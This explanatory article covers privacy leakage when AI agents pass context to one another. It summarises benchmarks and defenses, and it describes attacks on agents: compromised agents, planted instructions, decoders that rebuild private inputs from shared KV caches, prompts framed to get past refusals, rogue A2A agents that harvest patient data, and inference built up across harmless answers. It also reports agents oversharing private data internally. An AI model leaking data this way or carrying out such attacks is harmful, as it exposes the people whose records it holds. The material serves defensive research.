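# Passing context between AI agents without exposing embeddings or reasoning

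## What do agents pass to one another, and who can read it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a calendar or a database and exchanging messages with people or other agents. Its context is everything it has to work from at a given moment, including instructions, messages, documents, tool results, and stored memory. Agents that share a task need some of each other's context, and passing it from one agent to another is called a hand-off. Most hand-offs are ordinary text, but agents can also pass vectors, parts of a model's internal state, or encrypted blocks.

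An agent can pass another agent more than the task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, describes a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Someone who audited only the confirmation would have found nothing wrong.

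In a simplified version of that case, a clinic runs a coordinating agent that holds the record of a patient, Ana Ruiz. The record has ten fields: name, phone number, preferred appointment times, date of birth, home address, social security number, insurance number, diagnosis, medications and doctor's notes. The coordinating agent asks a scheduling agent run by another company to book a follow-up visit. The scheduler needs only the name, phone number and preferred times. The benchmark's records typically contain more fields that the task doesn't need. Across the 1,000 scenarios that El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote, the median record has 29 sensitive fields and the median task needs 3.

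### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose the coordinating agent's context includes the sentence "Ana Ruiz has diabetes and prefers mornings." The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state for "mornings" can contain information about "diabetes", so deleting the hidden state for "diabetes" at that point does not reliably remove the diagnosis.

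The mixing step is called attention. At each layer the model computes two more vectors for every token, a key and a value. To update a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and draws on their values in proportion to the match. The earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how agents exchange internal state, separates two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it generates one token at a time, using the cache and adding an entry for each new token.

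To write a token, the model converts the newest hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and picks one. The token leaves out much of what the hidden state reflects, including the words the model nearly chose and how close the choice was. Liu estimates that a single token carries no more than about 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it, with 4,096 or more numbers, has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. The ratio is a poor guide to how much a real message omits, because raw capacity measures storage space rather than useful content, and a message of many tokens carries far more than 17 bits.

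Many models work a problem out in intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and stores the keys and values for both in the same cache. In the clinic's case, the trace might read "the scheduler does not need to know about the diabetes, so leave it out". The booking request that follows would omit the diagnosis, but the trace would still contain it.

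An embedding model also runs the sentence's tokens through layers, but instead of writing a continuation, it condenses the final hidden states into one vector, called the embedding. It commonly does this by averaging the states or keeping the one at a chosen position. The embedding has the same length for a sentence as for a page, often around a thousand numbers. Training places texts of similar meaning close together, so a program can search a large collection by comparing vectors. Vector databases store embeddings for this purpose. The numbers look like noise to a person, but researchers have reconstructed text from them. Papers on model internals, including Liu's, also use "embedding" for the input vector of a single token, which is a different object.

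### Where an agent can hand something over

Each stage of this process leaves something that an agent could pass on.

| Form | What travels | What the recipient needs in order to use it | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The finished message | Any language model | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | The working behind the answer | Any language model | Yes |
| Encrypted reasoning block | The trace as ciphertext | The provider that encrypted it | No |
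| Embedding | One vector for a whole text | The same embedding model, for comparison | No |
| Hidden states | Vectors for chosen tokens and layers | A compatible model with accessible internals | No |
| KV cache | Keys and values for every token at every layer | The same model, or a learned converter | No |

When agents communicate in text, the sender generates the message token by token, and the receiver then runs all of it through its own layers. Liu estimates that this takes roughly twice the computation of generating the message alone. In latent communication, agents exchange hidden states or KV caches instead of text, both to avoid this second pass and to keep information lost when the sender chooses tokens.

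*Agent Primitives* (2026) passes context by joining the first agent's KV cache to the cache of the second agent's own instructions, layer by layer, and renumbering the positions so that the two form one continuous sequence. The second agent then writes as if it had read the first agent's text. It doesn't need the text itself, because a transformer (the standard design for language models) picks its next token from the stored keys and values alone. Both agents run the same model in the experiments, so that the vectors have the same meaning for each.

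Passing hidden states requires access to the internals of both models, which in practice means running open-weight models on machines the operator controls. A clinic that rents its models through a commercial interface can usually pass only text, embeddings, and any encrypted blocks the provider returns.

### Who might read it

Several parties could see Ana Ruiz's data in the course of one booking:

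- **A recipient authorized for only part of it.** This is the scheduler, if the coordinating agent sends the whole record. Nobody has to attack anything. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, take this as their central case: an agent that legitimately holds a value forwards it during routine coordination to an agent with no right to it. El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in the messages between agents in 68.8% of their test runs.
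- **A curious recipient.** It keeps to the rules of the exchange and tampers with nothing, but tries to extract more from the hand-off than the sender meant to give, for example by running a reconstruction program on an embedding. Ogundoyin and Ikram assume no limit on the computing effort that a passive reader can spend on what it sees.
- **Someone with access to logs or a vector database.** This could be an engineer, a monitoring contractor or a thief. Visible reasoning often ends up in the same logs as everything else the agents did.
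- **A compromised agent.** An attacker controls it, perhaps through a malicious tool or planted instructions, and so sees whatever other agents send it. For KV caches, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, assume an attacker who knows the model family, observes some or all of the shared caches and trains a decoder to reconstruct the private inputs.
- **The company hosting the model.** It computes the hidden states and the cache on its own hardware, so in ordinary use it has everything in usable form. El Yagoubi and colleagues name infrastructure providers among the possible readers of agents' messages and memory, but they exclude attackers with administrative access to the infrastructure from their threat model.

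Encrypting the connection stops none of these readers. Connections are usually encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web traffic. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current standard for TLS 1.3, specifies what TLS should provide even when an attacker controls the entire network: the server proves its identity, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can alter the data undetected. The endpoints here are the clinic's server and the scheduling company's server. An eavesdropper between them can see the ciphertext and estimate the length of the data, which TLS does not hide unless the endpoints add padding. The scheduler can decrypt every field the clinic sends, whether there are three or ten. Logs, databases and compromised agents are also behind an endpoint, where TLS no longer protects the data, and when the clinic calls a hosted model, the host is the endpoint.

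Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, guidance for a protocol that connects agents from different makers, requires TLS for data in transit. It separately recommends that developers protect the data agents store and leave unnecessary sensitive information out of what agents exchange.

### Confidentiality, integrity and inspectability

The clinic wants three things from a hand-off, and they are in tension with one another. Confidentiality means only authorized recipients can read or recover the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the hand-off. Inspectability means the operator, in this case the clinic, can check what its agents passed.

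OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its top ten for agent systems and cites spoofed messages that misdirected entire clusters of agents. TLS detects changes made to a message in transit, but not a false message that a compromised agent sends over a valid connection. Model state has the same weakness and is harder for a person to check. Both *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) and *KVMARK* (2026) treat the integrity of KV caches passed between agents as a separate problem from the speed and accuracy of the transfer, which most earlier work focused on.

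Plain text is much easier to inspect than latent communication. Liu considers this its decisive advantage, since people need to read agents' messages for debugging, audits and safety review. But it also means that every log of those messages contains readable patient data. Encrypting the messages so that only the recipient can open them prevents a thief from reading the logs, but it also prevents the clinic's own auditor from reading them.

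A KV cache may be both hard to audit and poor at protecting private data. An auditor cannot read it without special tools, but that is no evidence that an attacker cannot recover its contents. Asif and colleagues trained decoders that recovered private inputs from shared caches.

### What counts as a leak

Leakage occurs when data reaches, or can be recovered by, a party not authorized to have it. Two of the papers above show why the second half of that definition is necessary.

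El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as a leak when a sensitive field that the task doesn't require appears in any of seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produce. A field counts as appearing if its similarity score with the channel's content exceeds their threshold of 0.72. They use a score because an agent can reveal a diagnosis by paraphrasing it ("her blood sugar condition").

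That test does not depend on who receives the field. Ogundoyin and Ikram add the recipient by using a policy that specifies, for each combination of value, channel and recipient, whether the value may pass unchanged. They count a leak only if an unauthorized recipient can actually recover the value. Sending the diagnosis to the clinic's nursing agent is not a leak if that agent is authorized to have it, but sending it in readable form to the unauthorized scheduler is. If the scheduler receives the diagnosis as ciphertext it cannot decrypt, the data have crossed a boundary without leaking. This definition is more useful for vectors, model state and ciphertext, because what is sent may differ widely from what a reader can recover from it.

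Data minimization is the principle that a party should handle only the data a task requires. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) limits personal data to "what is necessary in relation to the purposes for which they are processed". In the United States, HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the federal health department's guidance on the HIPAA privacy rule, calls for reasonable steps toward the same goal. It exempts disclosures to health care providers for treatment, so a specialist may see the full record, but a company that only books appointments would be unlikely to qualify. Unlike confidentiality, minimization applies even among trusted parties. It also requires judgment about what is "necessary". In *AgentLeak*, two domain experts rated every field on a four-point scale, and a field was allowed only if both thought it probably or definitely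 required. Their agreement was substantial but not complete.

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where nothing is secret. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a patient who phones a health care provider to book an appointment and shares a phone number and medical history. If the recipient is instead an outside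 scheduling company, the medical history no longer belongs in the call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the theory to agents, for which permission to read context does not include permission to pass it to a third party.

Data minimization and contextual integrity can conflict. *The Claws in Plain Sight* includes minimization in its definition of contextual privacy, and *AgentLeak* cites contextual integrity while testing strict minimization. Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with secrecy or with minimal data. Suppose the coordinating agent adds a date of birth so that the scheduler can tell two patients named Ana Ruiz apart. That is a leak under the three-field rule, but contextual integrity may treat it as an ordinary part of booking a medical appointment.

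Nissenbaum also points out that raw signals such as mouse clicks or bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning of their own, so norms that refer to types of information don't cover them. Embeddings and KV caches present much the same difficulty, since a clinic has no customary rule about a list of 4,096 numbers. The workable way to classify them is by what a reader could recover from them, which has to be determined by experiment.

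## How much private data leaks when agents talk in plain text?

Plain-text messages between agents can be read directly, so researchers can measure leakage by checking which private facts appear in them. El Yagoubi and colleagues built AgentLeak to do this, with 250 scenarios in each of four fields: healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Every scenario has a private vault of all the sensitive fields the agents can see and an allowed set of the few that the task requires. Some of the vault's values are unique marker strings that are easy to find if an agent copies them. Others are fake identifiers in the correct format, such as social security numbers, or facts in ordinary prose.

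Half of the scenarios involve no attack. In a quarter of them, an attacker controls something the agents read, such as a web page, and in the remaining quarter, the attacker has compromised part of the system itself. The team ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. They discarded 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, which left 4,979 paired runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. All date from 2024, and current models may leak more or less.

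The detector has three tiers. It searches for the planted markers, then for patterns such as card numbers, and finally uses a small language model to check whether a passage conveys a private fact in other words. On 1,000 test passages, the markers alone caught 8% of leaks, markers and patterns together caught 18%, and all three tiers caught 93%. A filter that only matches patterns would therefore miss most leaks, because agents usually paraphrase private facts.

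El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leakage rates lower bounds because their detector misses some paraphrases. But the detector also flagged 4.8% of clean passages, and a single false alarm marks a whole run as leaking, so the true rates could be either higher or lower than reported. A domain expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

### Clean answers, leaking messages

At least one unneeded field leaked into the final output in 27.2% of the two-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of the single-agent runs. But 68.8% of the two-agent runs leaked in messages between the agents, and 46.7% leaked in shared memory. In total, 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked somewhere, since every run that leaked in memory also leaked in a message or the final output. The lower rate in final outputs may have little to do with using two agents. The coordinator received a more structured prompt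 than the single agent did, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have made its answers terser.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Clean output, leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
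| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The last column shows what an auditor would miss by reading only final outputs. The 41.7% is a share of all runs (2,076 of 4,979), although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as a share of violations. The auditor would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked at all. The share of runs that leaked data internally but had a clean final output was highest in healthcare, at 62.4%, and lowest in corporate work, at 24.6%.

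Messages leaked private data about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest kind of attack (66.3%). The paper also reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, where success means that any sensitive field got out through any channel. That figure is hard to interpret because runs without an attack leaked almost as often.

Leak rates depend heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, again without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked in messages. The team attributes the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but the 69.3% rate for its attack-free runs contradicts this explanation. Applying the 68.8% to another system would be a mistake. The finding that messages leak more than outputs is more reliable, since it held for all five models and in all four fields.

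AgentLeak can record seven channels, but it measured only outputs, messages and shared memory in every run. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Such data appeared in logs even more often, because logs include the agents' reasoning.

Common protections reduce leaks in final answers but do little to stop leaks inside the system. In scenarios without attacks, an output filter cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. An instruction to respect privacy reduced leaks in answers to 19% and internal leaks to 29%. The team then built a prototype that also redacted messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

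### How serious is an internal leak?

Many of these leaks may have harmed nobody. If one clinic runs both agents on its own machines, a diagnosis that passes between them has not left the clinic. El Yagoubi and colleagues account for this by distinguishing three levels of seriousness. At the first, an agent shares more than the task requires, which breaks a rule of data minimization. At the second, the extra copies make a later theft or accident more likely. At the third, someone without authorization obtains the data. AgentLeak measures the first level and the conditions for the second, and the team doesn't claim that every case is a breach.

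The objection is a good reason not to read 68.8% as a breach rate, but it is weaker when the agents belong to different organizations, as in Ana Ruiz's case.

The figures also don't show how much each run gave away, because a run that leaks one field counts the same as a run that leaks twenty. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount across 4,410 pairings of two agents and a task. Each agent held the memories of an invented person with about 147 personal attributes, and GPT-5 labeled which attributes were appropriate to share for each task. Over six turns of conversation, the sending agent revealed an average of about 0.8% of the inappropriate attributes with Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the lowest and highest rates among the models. The two studies are compatible, because a run that reveals one in a hundred inappropriate attributes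 counts as a leak in AgentLeak and as a 1% leakage rate in *Loose Lips*.

### Why agents tell each other too much

Agents leak private data partly because sharing helps with the task. In the dialogues of Sharma and colleagues, the model that leaked the most also shared the most necessary information, about 46% of the attributes the task needed, while the one that leaked the least shared about 25%. No model they tested combined high completeness with low leakage. Leakage also grew in longer conversations, with up to three times as much after six turns as after one.

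Models may also leak more private data to software than to people. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this by changing the sentence in the prompt that described the recipient. Across four models, 83.3% of replies leaked when the recipient was a human user and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. Both rates are high because the requests pressed for private records; with ordinary requests, 12% of replies leaked. The gap almost disappeared when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

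A technical setting may be enough to make a model reveal more private data, even when the recipient is human. In a follow-up, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 fields to a human user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The effect did not hold up for Llama 3.3 70B in the controlled test.

Telling agents to say less can make it harder for them to coordinate. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents with private calendars arranged meetings with one another. Agents that stayed silent to protect privacy sometimes failed to share how disruptive a time would be, which the group needed to know to divide the inconvenience fairly.

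### Who is connected to whom

AgentLeak's experiments used two agents, so they don't test what happens when several agents could receive a private fact. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that as they added agents, disclosure to the added agents rose from 0% to 52.2%, though the overall leakage rate barely changed.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, studied how the shape of a network affects how much private data leaks to an attacker inside it. They gave one agent a private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name and date of birth, and asked the whole group a harmless question about such documents. The prompt for another agent, the attacker, presented the search for information as necessary for the task, because models often refused when told outright to steal personal data. In each round, every agent read its neighbors' latest responses and wrote a new one.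 After at most ten rounds, the researchers counted the private items that the attacker could state or that a judge model could infer from the attacker's final response.

They arranged four, five or six agents in six kinds of network. These are the average shares of private items that the attacker recovered with six agents:

| Network | Connections | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everyone to everyone | 25.3% | 4.5% |
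| Star with ring | A hub, plus links between outer agents | 23.6% | 2.6% |
| Star | Everyone to one hub | 23.2% | 2.2% |
| Circle | Each agent to two neighbors | 17.0% | 3.3% |
| Tree | Branches from one root | 15.1% | 2.4% |
| Chain | A line | 13.0% | 2.2% |

With Llama, denser networks leaked more, and distance seems to account for most of the difference. In a six-agent chain where the agent at one end had the document, an attacker next to that agent recovered 21.8% of the items. An attacker two steps away recovered 13.5%, and one at the far end recovered 1.3%. Direct neighbors leaked at about the same rate in chains and complete networks, between 22% and 28%. Complete networks have a higher average because every agent is a direct neighbor of every other.

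Most leaks happened early, and the totals leveled off after three or four rounds. Times and places leaked most easily, while Social Security and card numbers almost never did. For the clinic, this suggests putting several steps between the agent that holds the patient record and any agent an outsider might control.

The choice of model affected leakage more than the choice of network. GPT-4o's highest average leakage was below Llama's lowest. The ranking of the networks by leakage also held much less strongly for the two GPT models. With six agents on GPT-4o-mini, for example, the tree leaked slightly more than the complete network. The study is small, with 25 tasks and 104 private items.

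### Harmless answers that add up

A private fact can leak even when no message contains it, because a recipient can work it out from several answers. Suppose a caller asks the clinic's booking agent when Ana Ruiz is coming in, and the agent replies that she has an appointment in room 12 on Tuesday at nine. The caller then asks the building agent what room 12 is used for on Tuesdays, and learns that it hosts the diabetes clinic. Together, the answers suggest that Ana Ruiz has diabetes, although neither agent has access to her diagnosis.

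*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes compositional leakage, in which the sensitive fact is a function of what the attacker already knew and what it has gathered from the agents' replies. Checking each reply by itself can't detect this leakage, because the same reply may be harmless to one recipient and give another the information it was missing.

The test used 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a different table. In one, the attacker tried to find out who had taken company-funded flights to Honolulu. It matched employee numbers on flights with payment records, then with names and departments, then with approvals, and identified one employee in marketing. Each scenario also had a harmless counterpart that required the same kind of combination, so an agent that refused everything would do badly.

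The simplest defense was to have each agent reason step by step before replying. In the "theory of mind" defense, the agent also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn from its whole series of questions. In self-voting, one agent made the decision several times and refused if any vote was to refuse. In the collaborative defense, the agents pooled their records of what the questioner had asked and been told, and any agent could veto a reply. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that failed, followed by the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

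| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Collaborative veto | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, Qwen stopped 31.1% of the attacks but also failed on 31.1% of the harmless requests. Gemini's two figures also matched each other. Step-by-step reasoning therefore gave neither model any ability to tell attacks from harmless requests, and the attacks that failed may have failed for the same reasons as the harmless requests. GPT-5 did distinguish between them. The collaborative veto preserved more harmless requests than theory of mind did for all three models. In its best result, with Gemini, the harmless request succeeded and its harmful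 counterpart failed in only 61.8% of pairs.

The experiment helped both the attacker and the defending agents. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, so it never had to discover which tables to combine. They also told the defending agents which combination was sensitive, except when testing plain step-by-step reasoning. A clinic could list a few such combinations, but it probably wouldn't think to include the room timetable. The collaborative veto requires agents to show one another their exchanges with the questioner, which creates more internal messages of the kind that leaked in AgentLeak.

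Refusals can also leak information. If the booking agent discusses every appointment except those at the diabetes clinic, its refusal to discuss a patient's appointment reveals that the appointment is at that clinic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about negotiations between organizations, where the other side can learn from a pattern of refusals and concessions, and concludes that controls on individual messages are only a partial solution.

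### Leakage along a chain

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) bounds how much the final output of a chain of agents can reveal about all their secrets when each agent reveals only a little about its own. The bound is based on mutual information. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated, and one bit if X settles a question about Y whose answer was equally likely to be yes or no.

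In their model, agent i receives the previous agent's output, some public input and its own secret Sᵢ, and produces an output Oᵢ. Suppose that each output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret, so that I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. For a chain of N agents, the theorem then states:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1)·ε₁ + 2^(N−2)·ε₂ + … + 2·ε_(N−1) + ε_N

With three agents that each reveal at most 0.1 bits, the limit is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 bits. With five agents it is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage grows exponentially along a chain and that the earliest agents need the strictest control.

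The theorem assumes that the secrets are statistically independent of one another, which a patient's diagnosis and medications are not. It also assumes that an earlier secret can influence later agents only through the output each agent passes to the next, so it doesn't apply to agents that share memory.

The same assumptions give a tighter bound, without the doubling. The last agent's output reveals at most ε_N about its own secret. It can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than the previous agent's output did, because that output is its only source of information about them. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent gives a total of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 0.3 bits for three agents and 0.5 for five. A leak by the first agent therefore counts no more than an equal leak by the last. Setting a limit for the whole chain is still good advice, since many small leaks can add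 up to a large one.

The experiments don't support the exponential claim either. Asif and Amiri report that on medical exam questions, with agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. But this figure averages what each agent's output revealed about its own secret, while the theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The rise shows only that individual agents leaked more, on average, in longer chains.

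The proposed remedy penalizes leakage during training. A small auxiliary network receives pairs of outputs and secrets, some genuine and some shuffled, and learns to tell them apart. The better it does this, the more the outputs must reveal about the secrets. Training then adjusts the agents to perform their task while making the genuine pairs harder to recognize. With two Llama agents, the share of cases in which an attacker failed to infer the secret rose from 42% to 81%, while the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 95% to 89%. With five agents, the attacker's failure rate rose from 21% to 70%, and the share of correct answers fell from 87% to 81%.

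The method requires access to the models' weights, so a clinic that rents its models could not use it. In the medical and financial tests, the secrets were items such as private prompts and routing information, so the results may not apply to patient records. A low leakage estimate may mean that the outputs reveal little, or that the auxiliary network missed a connection that a stronger attacker would find.

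## How can an agent send only what the recipient needs?

The clinic can control what its agents put into a message and what leaves its servers, even though it can't retrain a model it rents. Hand-off messages between companies will often follow the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for requests and replies between agents. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organizations have adopted it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

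The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the four objects that A2A standardizes. In the clinic's case, the scheduling agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. The coordinating agent reads the card and sends a message, whose parts can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The scheduling agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". When the task is finished, the scheduling agent returns an artifact, which here is the appointment confirmation.

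A central principle of A2A is opaque execution. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", and version 1.0 keeps this principle. The scheduler doesn't have to reveal how it searches for free slots, and the clinic's agent doesn't have to reveal its reasoning trace.

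But opaque execution only lets an agent withhold information; it doesn't stop the agent from pasting its trace, or Ana Ruiz's whole record, into a message. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes what an agent returns over A2A as a turn that includes reasoning, tool calls and progress reports. Opacity also has a drawback for the sender. As *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out, a client can't verify what the remote agent does with the data it receives.

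The protocol sets the format of a message, but the sender decides its content. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) criticized an early specification for having no privacy fields, only a closing line telling developers to obey the law and minimize sensitive data. Developers can add fields through extensions. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) lists four official examples as of May 2026: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. Traceability adds identifiers for following a request across systems but doesn't provide tamper-evident logs.

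A2A also gives the clinic limited assurance about who the recipient is. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that the specification makes authentication optional. Lotfi and colleagues analyzed the text of version 1.0 and identified 11 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit while following the specification, though they didn't attack running systems. Agents describe their own skills and nobody has to verify them, so a rogue agent could advertise appointment booking, collect patient data and return a made-up confirmation without triggering a protocol error. Agents can sign their cards, but a signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. As Ghumare says, the clinic must still decide whether to trust the organization that holds the signing key.

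### A form with three fields

The simplest control is a fixed schema. The clinic's software accepts a hand-off to the scheduler only as structured data with three named fields (name, phone number and preferred times) and rejects anything with a fourth field. A2A can carry these fields as a structured-data part, but the clinic has to define and enforce the schema. Ordinary code checks each hand-off, so nothing the model writes can change the rules. The code also doesn't need to recognize a diagnosis to keep it out, because the schema has no field for one.

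Software that connects separate organizations commonly accepts unknown fields. Schifter's team at Eon, a cloud data company, attaches structured information to its agents' answers, and its rule is to check types, allow unknown fields and never raise an error. This keeps the service running when two independently deployed agents disagree about a schema, which happens often. In the clinic's case, however, the rule would let the diagnosis through as an unknown field. A schema meant to protect privacy has to reject unknown fields, so some bookings will fail when one company updates its form before the other.

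A schema also does little to control what agents write inside a permitted field. The coordinating agent could fill in the preferred times as "mornings, before her insulin". The clinic can prevent this by replacing free text with a choice of time slots. Names still need free text, but the clinic can limit their length and check them against the patient register.

The harder problem is knowing in advance what the task needs. A three-field form has nowhere to put the date of birth that would tell two patients named Ana Ruiz apart. Schemas therefore work well for bookings, which are all much alike, but poorly for a request such as "help this patient sort out her care". Using the form also doesn't hide who sent it, so a request from a diabetes clinic suggests the diagnosis even if it contains only the three permitted fields.

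### Asking the model to judge each disclosure

When nobody can list the necessary fields beforehand, the agent could decide what to send case by case. Models are good at recognizing private information, but they often fail to protect it. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time. When the same model carried out tasks as an agent, it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases, despite a prompt to be discreet. Its reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. The model typically noted that all the information was relevant, then drafted the email.

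Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is an extra prompt that makes the model reason about privacy before it acts. First the model lists every flow of information the task implies, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then marks each flow "yes" or "no", with a short reason. Finally it writes the message, omitting or generalizing whatever it marked "no". An operator can add rules, such as HIPAA's. For Ana Ruiz, the model should approve sharing her phone number and reject sharing her diagnosis.

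Wang and colleagues used 493 test cases to compare PrivacyChecker with a plain instruction to be discreet. A second model rated each action's helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leaks, plain instruction | Leaks, PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 / 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 / 2.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 2.64 / 2.57 |
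| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 / 2.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 36.1% | 11.8% | 2.62 / 2.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 / 2.65 |

The paper claims a reduction of over 75% across diverse models, but only DeepSeek-R1 achieves this. The small Qwen model's reduction is 39%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better with or without the extra prompt.

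Writing the judgments down mattered a lot for weaker models. When Wang and colleagues let Qwen3-14B (without reasoning) judge the flows without writing its judgments down, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. They also examined the 36 cases where DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In 11, it judged correctly but leaked the information anyway, so the gap between judgment and action had narrowed but not closed. It overlooked the flow in three cases, and the other four came mainly from unreliable grading.

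PrivacyChecker is less effective in workflows that use more tools. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports tests of OpenAI's o3 in live settings, where agents used real tools such as Gmail or emailed each other. PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three.

Microsoft also describes training a model to better judge what to share, by rewarding it for completing tasks and penalizing it for inappropriate disclosures. This reduced the leak rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 52.9% to 33.9%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The same training didn't reduce leaks from Llama 3.1 8B, which leaked 18.2% of the time before training and 18.5% after.

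At the clinic, the most likely failure is that the model applies a reasonable norm to the wrong recipient. In Microsoft's example, an assistant booking a medical appointment should share the patient's "relevant history". If the model applied that norm to an outside scheduling company, it would send the company Ana Ruiz's diagnosis, along with a plausible written justification. The same model judges the disclosure and writes the message, so neither step has an independent check.

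### Replacing values with stand-ins

Omitting a field is safest when the recipient has no use for it. But sometimes a recipient has to carry or match a value without reading it. For example, if the scheduling company's software requires an insurance number to create a booking but only forwards it to the insurer, the clinic could send a stand-in for the real number.

A pseudonym is a consistent substitute, such as "Patient 4417" for Ana Ruiz. It lets the recipient see that two messages concern the same person without learning who she is.

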